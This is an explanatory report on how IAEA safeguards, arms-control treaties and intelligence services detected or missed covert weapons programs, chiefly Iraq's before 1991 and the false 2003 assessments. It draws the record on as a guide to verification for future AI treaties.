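# How well nonproliferation regimes have caught covert weapons programs, and what that suggests for limits on AI

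## What do nonproliferation regimes check, and what counts as catching a covert program?

Nonproliferation regimes are the treaties, inspections, export controls and intelligence sharing by which governments try to keep more states from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Most states that joined have, as far as anyone knows, kept their word, but some did the forbidden work in secret. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, lists five that did so under the nuclear treaty alone: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria. How reliably and how early did anyone catch such states, and did getting caught stop them?

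People who propose international limits on AI study this record because those limits would depend on catching cheats quickly, and governments have worked harder on that problem for nuclear weapons than for anything else. Baker (2023) makes this case in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, but cautions that states will probably accept less intrusive verification for AI as long as they consider its dangers low.

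### The nuclear treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The five states that already had the bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep it. Every other state that signed promised never to build one and to let inspectors check. In return, these states kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which most of them took to include the machinery for enriching uranium. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. So does North Korea, which joined and then announced that it was leaving, as any member may do on three months' notice.

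The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which is older than the treaty, does the checking. President Eisenhower proposed such a body to the United Nations in 1953, and it began work in 1957 to spread nuclear energy and make sure that nobody used its help for military purposes. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, whose drafters thought that "a system of inspection superimposed on an otherwise uncontrolled exploitation of atomic energy" would not be enough. The system governments built two decades later, in which inspectors visit national nuclear programs, came fairly close to that.

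### Why inspectors follow the material

A nuclear bomb needs a design and a few kilograms of the right metal, and the metal is much harder to get. The uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima had a design so simple that its builders never tested it. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and give off radiation, as Baker points out, so inspectors can track them in ways they could never track drawings or know-how.

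A state can get bomb material by enriching uranium or by making plutonium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants, which now usually use fast-spinning centrifuges, raise that share. Most power reactors run on 3 to 5%, weapon designers prefer about 90%, and the IAEA calls anything from 20% up "highly enriched". Plutonium forms in a reactor as the fuel burns, and a reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates out the plutonium. Much of this equipment has a civilian use. A centrifuge hall that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so the hall alone doesn't show whether a state has no weapons program or is a few weeks from having enough material for a bomb.

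The IAEA measures nuclear material against the significant quantity, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these figures exist to set the agency's inspection goals and allow for losses in processing. They are neither a critical mass nor the minimum a bomb needs, though people often mistake them for the minimum. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, but Moore describes the agency as already short of money and its member states as treating the number as a political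 question. A capable state might therefore be able to build a weapon from less material than the inspections are designed to detect.

The goal also covers timing. The agency's model agreement, as reproduced in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, aims for the "timely detection" of a significant quantity leaving peaceful use, and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. The agency has traditionally taken "timely" to mean within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts.

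### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to verify that nuclear material is not going into weapons. Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under these checks.

The process begins with a declaration by the state. Under the IAEA's model agreement (INFCIRC/153), the state must keep a national system of accounts for nuclear material and report to the agency what material it has, where it is, and how each plant is laid out.

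Inspectors then check the books. For each plant and period, they take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is physically there at the end. With fuel rods this is mostly counting. In plants that handle powder, liquid or gas, the two figures never match exactly, because material sticks to pipes and every instrument has some error. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Statisticians can judge whether a gap is bigger than error would explain, but at a large plant they can't use the books alone to rule out a small theft.

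Seals and cameras help to fill that gap. Inspectors seal a container after measuring it, and if the seal is intact on their next visit, they don't need to measure it again. Cameras and radiation monitors watch the places where material could move. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes laser curtains that detect any intrusion into a storage area and software that picks out the relevant frames from surveillance footage. It reports that the agency's cameras, seals and monitors were more than 99.9% reliable in the year to June 2025. This equipment keeps a continuous record only of material that inspectors have already seen.

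Inspectors also visit facilities, where they compare records with the material on site, measure radiation, and take samples to send to the agency's laboratories outside Vienna or to partner laboratories in member states. They swab surfaces as well, a technique called environmental sampling. Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles of uranium, and a laboratory can tell from a single particle how highly the uranium was enriched. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities.

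Finally, the agency draws a conclusion about each state every year. The weaker conclusion is that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The stronger one, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material did, which means the agency also found no sign of anything undeclared. For 2025, the agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still working towards it for another 63 that had signed up to the fullest checks, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the agency's board in June. About a dozen states with little or no nuclear material still have outdated agreements that suspend most reporting and inspection, and the agency no longer draws conclusions about them.

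### Looking for what nobody declared

These checks start from what the state declares, and a state with a secret plant will leave it off the list. People argued for years about whether inspectors could look for undeclared plants. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could examine only what Iraq had declared. The retrospective *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* treats this as a misreading, since the model agreement covers all material in all peaceful activities. That seems right as a reading of the text, and the IAEA's member states now speak of verifying both the "correctness and completeness" of a declaration. Still, the former inspectors had accurately described how inspections worked in practice. The agreement allowed special inspections at other places, but the agency had to ask the state first, and it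 almost never did.

The discovery of Iraq's hidden program after the 1991 Gulf War pushed governments to act, and in 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must declare far more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and can take environmental samples at sites the state never declared. Baker stresses that the political bar for such visits is much lower than before, because the agency requests access routinely, without accusing anyone.

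The wider information also lets IAEA analysts map the routes by which each state could obtain one significant quantity of material for a bomb, including through hidden plants, and estimate how long each route would take. They class a route of two years or less as "near term" and one of five years or more as "long term", and they give shorter routes more attention.

Baker finds that the combination of a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol has had no known major failure, while the older system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. This is encouraging, but the Additional Protocol is voluntary, so a good part of the clean record may come from honest states accepting the stricter checks. In mid-2025, by the IAEA's count, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, and a government that is hiding something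 has a strong reason to be among the other 47. Iran signed a protocol but never ratified it and applied it only provisionally.

The IAEA also has no spies. It buys commercial satellite images, reads trade data and scientific papers, and otherwise relies on governments to share what their intelligence services find. Governments don't have to share it. Under Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), members "should" share whatever "would, in the judgement of the member, be helpful". A government may keep quiet to protect a source, or because it plans to deal with the suspect some other way. It may also pass on something false. Inspectors then have to check the tip, often without knowing where it came from.

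### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member without exception. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. On paper, its strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but it must make its accusation openly. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it.

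The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Members exchange some information voluntarily, and a member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, joined it, and then ran an enormous biological weapons program for well over a decade. Western governments learned the program's scale mostly from defectors. Negotiators spent years working on an inspection system, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

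Export controls restrict supply. After India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on lists of goods that they would sell only under conditions. They promised to be especially restrained in selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment. These controls make a program slower and more expensive. They also produce evidence, since orders for an odd grade of steel or a suspicious number of vacuum pumps leave a trail, even when sellers refuse them.

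### Misses, catches and false alarms

A miss is a program that outsiders fail to find while finding it could still make a difference. The state gets its weapon, gives up for its own reasons, or some other event, such as a lost war, exposes the program. A late catch comes while the program is running but after the state has done the hard part and holds bomb material, a working plant to make it, or a stock of chemical agent. A timely catch comes before that, early enough for governments to respond. A false alarm is a judgment that a covert program exists when it does not.

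The same program can count as both a catch and a miss, because an intelligence service may know of a plant for years before any inspector does. The detection lag, the time from a program's start to its discovery, therefore means little unless one also knows who made the discovery. Misses are also hard to count, since programs that nobody found don't appear in any records. Analysts who treat every unexplained purchase as a sign of a bomb will miss fewer programs but raise more false alarms about innocent states.

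Catching a program here means only detecting it, or having good grounds to think that it exists. Proving it is harder, because the evidence must persuade governments that would rather not believe it, and the best evidence is often a secret that its owner won't publish. The safeguards agreement partly avoids this problem by not requiring inspectors to show that the material was meant for a bomb. It is enough that the material was diverted "for purposes unknown". The Vienna research center VCDNP (2022) likewise interprets "diversion" in its ordinary sense of turning something to a different use.

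In other cases, inspectors don't know enough to either accuse a state or clear it. Iran has accumulated more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, and the head of the IAEA has said that without Iran's cooperation he cannot "provide assurance" that its program is exclusively peaceful. In June, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington group that follows the agency's reports closely, noted that verification in Iran had stopped after 28 February.

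Enforcement is a separate step, and inspectors mostly have no part in it. Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, they report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The board calls on the offending state to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical help, ask for the return of materials and suspend a state's membership rights. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either, and those are the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

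## How did Iraq hide its nuclear program from inspectors until 1991?

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear site, the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, twice a year. They knew of two research reactors there, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), who led one of the inspection teams after the Gulf War, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Iraqi engineers were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings there.

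Iraq spent more than $1 billion trying at least five enrichment methods, according to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), which draws on Iraqi documents, interviews and Albright's own work as an inspector. The leadership formally committed to enrichment in late 1981, a few months after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, and decided to keep the work as secret as possible.

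### An old method

Iraq's first choice for enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation. The United States had used this method to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then dropped it because it was so expensive. The machines, which American engineers called calutrons, give uranium atoms an electric charge and shoot them through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more than the path of uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors.

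An Iraqi study in 1981 judged centrifuges too difficult. Calutrons wasted uranium and needed a great deal of labor, but the United States had declassified much of the technology and the main equipment was on no export control list. They were also large machines without fast-moving parts, which inexperienced engineers could build domestically. Export controls did work against some of Iraq's other efforts. Refusals by foreign suppliers severely hampered its work on laser enrichment, according to *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary of IAEA findings by the Federation of American Scientists. Controls on modern equipment did much less to stop Iraq from using calutrons, a method from the 1940s.

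The first Iraqi machine separated uranium in January 1986, and larger ones began enriching at Tuwaitha in the spring of 1988. By then a Yugoslav company was putting up buildings for a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, which was to hold 90 machines and make 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Iraq buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used. It also began building a copy at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km northwest of the capital, and used only Iraqi builders there. Albright thinks Iraq wanted two plants so that if an enemy found and destroyed one, the other might survive.

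The electromagnetic machines worked badly. Only eight of the large ones were in place at Tarmiya by January 1991. In their best month, November 1990, they made about 150 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 4%, which Albright puts at roughly 5% of the design output. In all, the electromagnetic program produced about 1.3 kg of low-enriched uranium and almost no highly enriched uranium. A second team had taken up centrifuges after all, with extensive help from German specialists from 1988, but was still a few years from a plant that could supply a bomb. So the inspectors missed a very large program, but it had not yet produced a useful amount of bomb material.

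### Why inspectors and intelligence services missed it

In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Baute, who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the failure on the assumption governments shared at the time that states that had signed the treaty would keep their word, so the agency only had to verify their declarations. The agency also had little information to support a special inspection. Thorne recalls years of press speculation about secret work but no hard information. National intelligence services held what little other information there was, and they gave the agency censored versions only after the war.

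Foreign intelligence services seem to have noticed Iraq's centrifuge program but missed its calutrons. The first post-war inspection team, in May 1991, was looking for a suspected centrifuge program. Analysts would have been more likely to find the centrifuges if they were following purchases, because Iraq had imported 100 tons of special steel for the rotors and parts for several thousand machines, while it built the calutrons largely at home. One American official later said that the first hint of the calutrons may have come from particles on Western hostages whom Iraq released in December 1990. Coalition aircraft bombed the calutron plant at Tarmiya in January 1991, but the inspectors who visited the ruins in May still couldn't tell what the plant had been for.

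Baute argues that the agency would have known more about Iraq's intentions before the invasion of Kuwait if Iraq had declared more and the agency had put that together with the "quite numerous open sources" of the late 1980s and tips from other governments. He may be right, but he wrote this in 2004, and by then it was clear which clues mattered.

### The plan to use inspected fuel

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had highly enriched uranium in research reactor fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied and IAEA inspectors checked. Iraq had made no bomb material of its own, and in mid-August the leadership ordered its engineers to build one bomb from this fuel.

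The fresh fuel contained about 12.6 kg of uranium-235, about half of the IAEA's significant quantity. Nearly all of it was in Soviet fuel enriched to 80%. Another 35.6 kg was in fuel that had already been in a reactor, which made it radioactive and slow to process. The engineers planned to extract the uranium chemically, enrich part of it further in a set of 50 centrifuges, turn it into metal and put it in an implosion device, which uses explosives to squeeze the metal until a chain reaction starts. They were ready to begin the extraction in January 1991, when bombing destroyed the extraction equipment at Tuwaitha.

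Nobody knows whether inspectors would have caught the diversion in time, because the bombing came first. Inspectors visited only twice a year, so Iraq could have worked on the fuel for months between visits.

Estimates of how close Iraq was to a bomb vary widely, partly because they cover different questions. The shortest are for a bomb made from the seized fuel. Iraq's leaders wanted the bomb within six months. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes a US National Intelligence Estimate that gave six months to a year for a device if Iraq had highly enriched uranium. Several experts familiar with the inspections estimated 6 to 24 months. Albright finds that the work had fallen several months behind by January 1991, and that Iraq was unlikely to finish before that summer or the end of the year. The Iraqi scientists thought they could not have assembled a device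 before the end of 1992. A warhead small enough for a missile would have taken longer.

A bomb made from uranium that Iraq enriched itself would have taken longer. In April 1992 weapon designers from the United States, Britain, France and Russia concluded that bottlenecks could have delayed a working bomb by at least three years, but they were judging the long-term program, before Iraq admitted to the crash plan. IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) puts the first device from home-made uranium no earlier than late 1992. Given how poorly the machines at Tarmiya ran, that date looks too early. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), a historian who worked in the archives, thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it hadn't invaded Kuwait.

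### How the program came out

In April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect and destroy it. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), got the same job for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA's Action Team for Iraq started with a leader, three senior professionals and two clerks.

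Iraq first declared that it had no weapons-usable material. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports to the Security Council, says that Iraq's second declaration, nine days later, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant but left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, the centrifuge sites and the weapon design centre at Al Atheer.

The first inspectors arrived in mid-May. Iraqi staff readily led them to the declared reactor fuel, some of which they had buried in farmland during the bombing. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, someone had stripped the ruined buildings of equipment, wrecked some of them further after the air raids, and scattered debris from other places to cover the traces. The inspectors also noticed that Tarmiya, which Iraq called a transformer factory, had needed far too much electricity for one.

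Two pieces of intelligence then changed the search. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets, near Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. An Iraqi defector also told American officials about the calutrons. Veterans of the American wartime program studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya.

The second team went looking for the magnets in late June. Guards kept the team out of a military camp for three days, and the magnets were gone by the time it got in. When new information placed them at another camp, the inspectors arrived there unannounced. Guards stopped them at the gate again, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed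 the convoy.

On 7 July 1991, with the Security Council threatening tougher measures, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The Iraqi leadership had committed to enrichment in 1981, so the program went undetected for more than nine years, and it was discovered only because Iraq had lost a war. Inspectors and intelligence services had both missed the program before they found it together.

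Baute also counts environmental sampling among the techniques that uncovered the program, and says it has since become one of the agency's most effective tools.

Iraq still denied that it had worked on a weapon. In late September the sixth inspection team, acting on an intelligence tip, entered two buildings in central Baghdad and found the weapon program's records. Iraqi officials seized most of the papers for about six hours and, by Iraq's later account, removed everything on weapon design. The next day the inspectors refused to hand over another batch, so the authorities held them in a parking lot for four days while television crews filmed. The documents the team kept included a progress report on an implosion weapon. In October Iraq admitted to weapons research and then to the real purpose of Al Atheer.

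### What Iraq still held back

By November 1992 the IAEA had destroyed most of what it had found, including more than 50,000 square metres of buildings, and by February 1994 it had removed the last of the reactor fuel that Iraq had planned to use for its bomb. But Iraq had still not told inspectors about the crash plan or much of the centrifuge and weapon design work.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised all of Iraq's programs for weapons of mass destruction, fled to Jordan. Without waiting to hear what he would reveal, the government took inspectors to a farm that had belonged to him and gave them a cache of documents, which it said he had hidden on his own orders. According to Albright, inspectors received more than 500,000 pages, 17 tonnes of special steel, and enough carbon fiber for more than 1,000 centrifuges. Iraq also admitted to the crash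 plan.

Inspectors were further from exposing the biological weapons program. UNSCOM had found that Iraq imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. Within weeks of Kamel's defection it dropped that denial too. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Iraq disclosed efforts to make 200 biological warheads. Two years later UNSCOM (1997) still had an international panel of experts reviewing Iraq's account of the program.

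Baute insists that the inspectors had broadly uncovered the nuclear program well before 1995. This is largely right for plants and machines, since inspectors found relatively little new equipment after 1992, and Iraq itself handed over most of that after Kamel left. They knew much less about Iraq's plans and its engineers' progress. Albright reports that Iraq had kept many of its weapon teams together, which suggested that it meant to restart the program.

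### Why inspection worked, and how rare the conditions were

From 1994 the IAEA had inspectors living in Baghdad who could go anywhere without notice. In the first two years they made more than 600 monitoring visits, took samples from rivers and lakes, and found nothing forbidden. By 1998 the agency saw no sign that Iraq could still make a meaningful amount of bomb material. It added that finding no sign of forbidden work did not prove there was none, and that Iraq had probably kept documents and samples of components. The agency withdrew its inspectors that December, shortly before American and British air strikes.

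The inspectors in Iraq had advantages that inspectors almost never have elsewhere. Iraq had just lost a war and had accepted inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Albright and Hamza (1998) point out in *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program* that sanctions cut off many of the imports Iraq needed for its enrichment work. Inspectors could demand to see any place, person or document, and governments gave them spy plane photographs and tips. Baute asks whether a verification body could "dream of better conditions", but says the job was still far from easy. Some of the most important facts came out only four years later, after a family quarrel.

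*Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm*, a study of IAEA missions in Iraq, South Africa, Libya and North Korea, concludes that technical capability never limited the missions' success. Inspectors finished fairly quickly in South Africa and Libya, whose governments wanted to prove they had given up their programs, while the missions in Iraq and North Korea dragged on or remained unfinished. The terms imposed on Iraq may even have discouraged honesty. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma*, Iraq's leaders expected each new admission to make the lifting of sanctions less likely, though continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

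### The reform

Inspectors had wide powers in Iraq because it had been defeated in war. Governments then tried to give ordinary inspectors some of the tools that had worked there. In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency could ask for special inspections at undeclared sites. The following year the agency began Programme 93+2, a review meant to take two years. In 1995 the board approved the measures that existing agreements allowed, such as environmental sampling at places inspectors could already enter. Broader declarations and access needed new legal authority, and two more years of negotiation produced the Additional Protocol.

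Baute argues that with these powers inspectors would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is convincing for Tuwaitha, which they already visited twice a year and where they only needed access to more buildings. It is less convincing for Tarmiya, which Iraq passed off as a factory and whose power lines it had buried. Someone would have had to suspect the site first, and Iraq would have had to accept the protocol. Albright estimates that if Iraq started from low-enriched uranium, a plant with about a third of Tarmiya's planned machines could make enough material for about one bomb a year and would be difficult to detect without intrusive inspections.

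## Why was Iraq thought to have banned weapons in 2003?

After the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, nobody could check for weapons on the ground for almost four years. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, giving these weapons as their main reason. They found that Iraq had no stockpiles and no nuclear program.

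### What the agencies claimed

US intelligence agencies made their case in a National Intelligence Estimate, a paper that gives their joint judgment. Members of Congress asked for it in September 2002, during the debate about going to war, and the agencies finished it by 1 October. It was their first estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*.

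The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002), which the White House later declassified, stated that Iraq had biological weapons and probably 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. Most agencies thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it got bomb material from abroad. Its analysts admitted that they lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of these programs. The State Department's intelligence bureau found the nuclear evidence inadequate and refused to give a date for a bomb.

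The CIA published an unclassified version three days later. Its key judgments were almost identical, according to the Senate committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, but it left out the admission and the State Department's dissent.

### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminum tubes, and soon obtained samples from a shipment on its way there. CIA analysts decided that the tubes were rotors, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge. The tubes became the main evidence that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium again.

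The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, disagreed. The WMD Commission, appointed by President Bush after the war and led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, described the dispute in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). The department's Oak Ridge laboratory found that the tubes could be used to enrich uranium, but badly. A centrifuge made from them would do only a fifth to a quarter as much work as Iraq's best centrifuge before 1991. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was ordering enough tubes for about ten times that many. The tubes also matched the casing of an Iraqi 81 mm artillery rocket in alloy, diameter and wall thickness, and Iraq had told inspectors about that rocket in 1996.

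The US Army's experts on conventional weapons should have noticed that the tubes matched an Iraqi rocket, but they said the tubes would make poor rockets. Their two main rocket analysts later said they hadn't known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, which the Energy Department had circulated in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency decided this was unnecessary because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. By then hardly any evidence could have changed the analysts' minds, and when Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called it a cover story.

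One puzzle was why Iraq wanted such precise tubes for a simple rocket. After the war, investigators learned that the rockets scattered badly and that the engineers, under pressure from a demanding boss, had tightened the tube specifications without working out what caused the scatter.

### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of natural uranium. Iraq already had about 500 tonnes of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium at Tuwaitha, but the IAEA checked that stock every year, so a secret supply would have been useful.

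In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador who knew Niger, to ask about the deal. A former prime minister told him he knew of no such contract, though he recalled an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that he thought had wanted to discuss uranium. The State Department's analysts called the claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Most agencies gave them little weight, and the October estimate mentioned the deal but left it out of its key judgments.

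A week after the estimate came out, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents that purported to record the sale. The CIA's analysts didn't get copies for months. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA then received the papers and immediately saw that they were forgeries. They contained misspelled words and incorrect official titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew the original reports in April, after the invasion.

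### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum abroad. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. He said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants that could evade inspectors. Largely because of him, analysts who had written that Iraq could have biological weapons began to write, with "high confidence", that it had them.

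The foreign service refused to let Americans question him, saying among other things that he spoke no English. When an American official met him in May 2000, his English was excellent and he seemed badly hung over. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his story but that some of his behavior was typical of a fabricator. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that the trucks in his story were supposed to use. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

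The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service never checked Curveball's background, because it thought its job was only to pass on his reports and that analysts should judge him. Three other sources seemed to back him up, with one report each. One of them later recanted. Another was a known fabricator. The agency had sent out a warning about him in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts used it again in the October estimate. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, relied on the same sources when he made the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Nobody had told him about the doubts. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

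### What the inspectors found

Under threat of war, Iraq let inspectors back in, and they started work on 27 November 2002. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the new UN inspectorate for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei headed the IAEA. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before it left on 18 March 2003. The IAEA had made 218 inspections at 141 sites by 7 March.

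UNMOVIC found a few empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew further than the UN's 150 km limit. It supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. The October estimate had been right about the missiles. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. He also said that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the Niger papers were fakes. The IAEA had answered the nuclear question correctly in a little over three months.

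Blix was less definite. Iraqi records left 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for, and in January he told the Council that without evidence to the contrary he had to assume they might still exist. He said the remaining work would take months.

None of this led American officials to reconsider. The CIA held to its view of the tubes and attributed the lack of evidence partly to Iraqi concealment. Vice President Cheney said on television on 16 March, four days before the invasion began, that ElBaradei was wrong. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney 2008) lists press reports of American hostility to Blix, including a New York Times article from early March on how the White House had come to see him as a dead end.

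### What the search after the war found

The Iraq Survey Group, which the Pentagon and the CIA set up, searched occupied Iraq from May 2003 to September 2004. Its first head, David Kay, resigned in January 2004 and said that the prewar assessments had been "almost all wrong" (The Washington Times, 2004). His successor, Charles Duelfer, published the final report that autumn.

Duelfer's team concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and never tried to restart it. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and probably the rest of its bulk agent by 1992, and UN inspectors supervised the demolition of its last large biological plant in 1996. The team found no mobile germ plants, and two trailers that the CIA had taken for them were almost certainly for making hydrogen. It also found no substantial chemical stocks and no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical weapons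 after 1991.

The WMD Commission told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong". It blamed poor collection, serious errors of analysis, and the agencies' failure to tell policymakers how much of their case rested on assumption. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed any judgment, though it had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence. Some of its own evidence does suggest political influence. The Energy Department had rejected the aluminum tubes as evidence of a nuclear program but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding one, on other evidence that the commission considered very thin. The department's analyst denied any pressure, but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program.

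In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a retired senior civil servant, reached similar conclusions. According to RFE/RL (2004), an American-funded broadcaster, it found that some intelligence had come from untried agents and that the government's public dossier had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. The committee found no deliberate distortion. Unlike the Americans, it still considered the claim that Iraq had sought African uranium well founded, because Britain had intelligence besides the forged papers. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

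### Why Iraq did not clear itself

Iraq at first tried to hide some of its weapons from the UN. When inspections proved more intrusive than Saddam Hussein expected, he had the weapons destroyed in secret and without records. Iraqi officials later said truthfully that the weapons were gone, but they could not prove it. After a sixteen-month search of the occupied country, Duelfer told the US Senate that he still could not "definitively" answer some questions about leftover stocks, though he judged that there were none, RFE/RL reported.

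Saddam probably did not bluff about having banned weapons, although a popular explanation is that he feared looking weak and kept the world guessing to deter Iran. That explanation comes mainly from his FBI interrogation, in which he said he feared an Iranian invasion, and from an Iraqi general who spoke of "deterrence by doubt". The historian Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, reports that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of captured Iraqi records, and that the general later took his remark back. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his leadership that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw".

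Saddam's fear of a coup explains more of his behavior. The Special Security Organization, which had hidden the weapons in 1991, also protected him from being overthrown. Inspectors wanted access to it to learn how the earlier deception had worked. He refused because American intelligence had penetrated the inspections and the United States was trying to get rid of him. Analysts in Washington took the refusal as a sign that he still had weapons.

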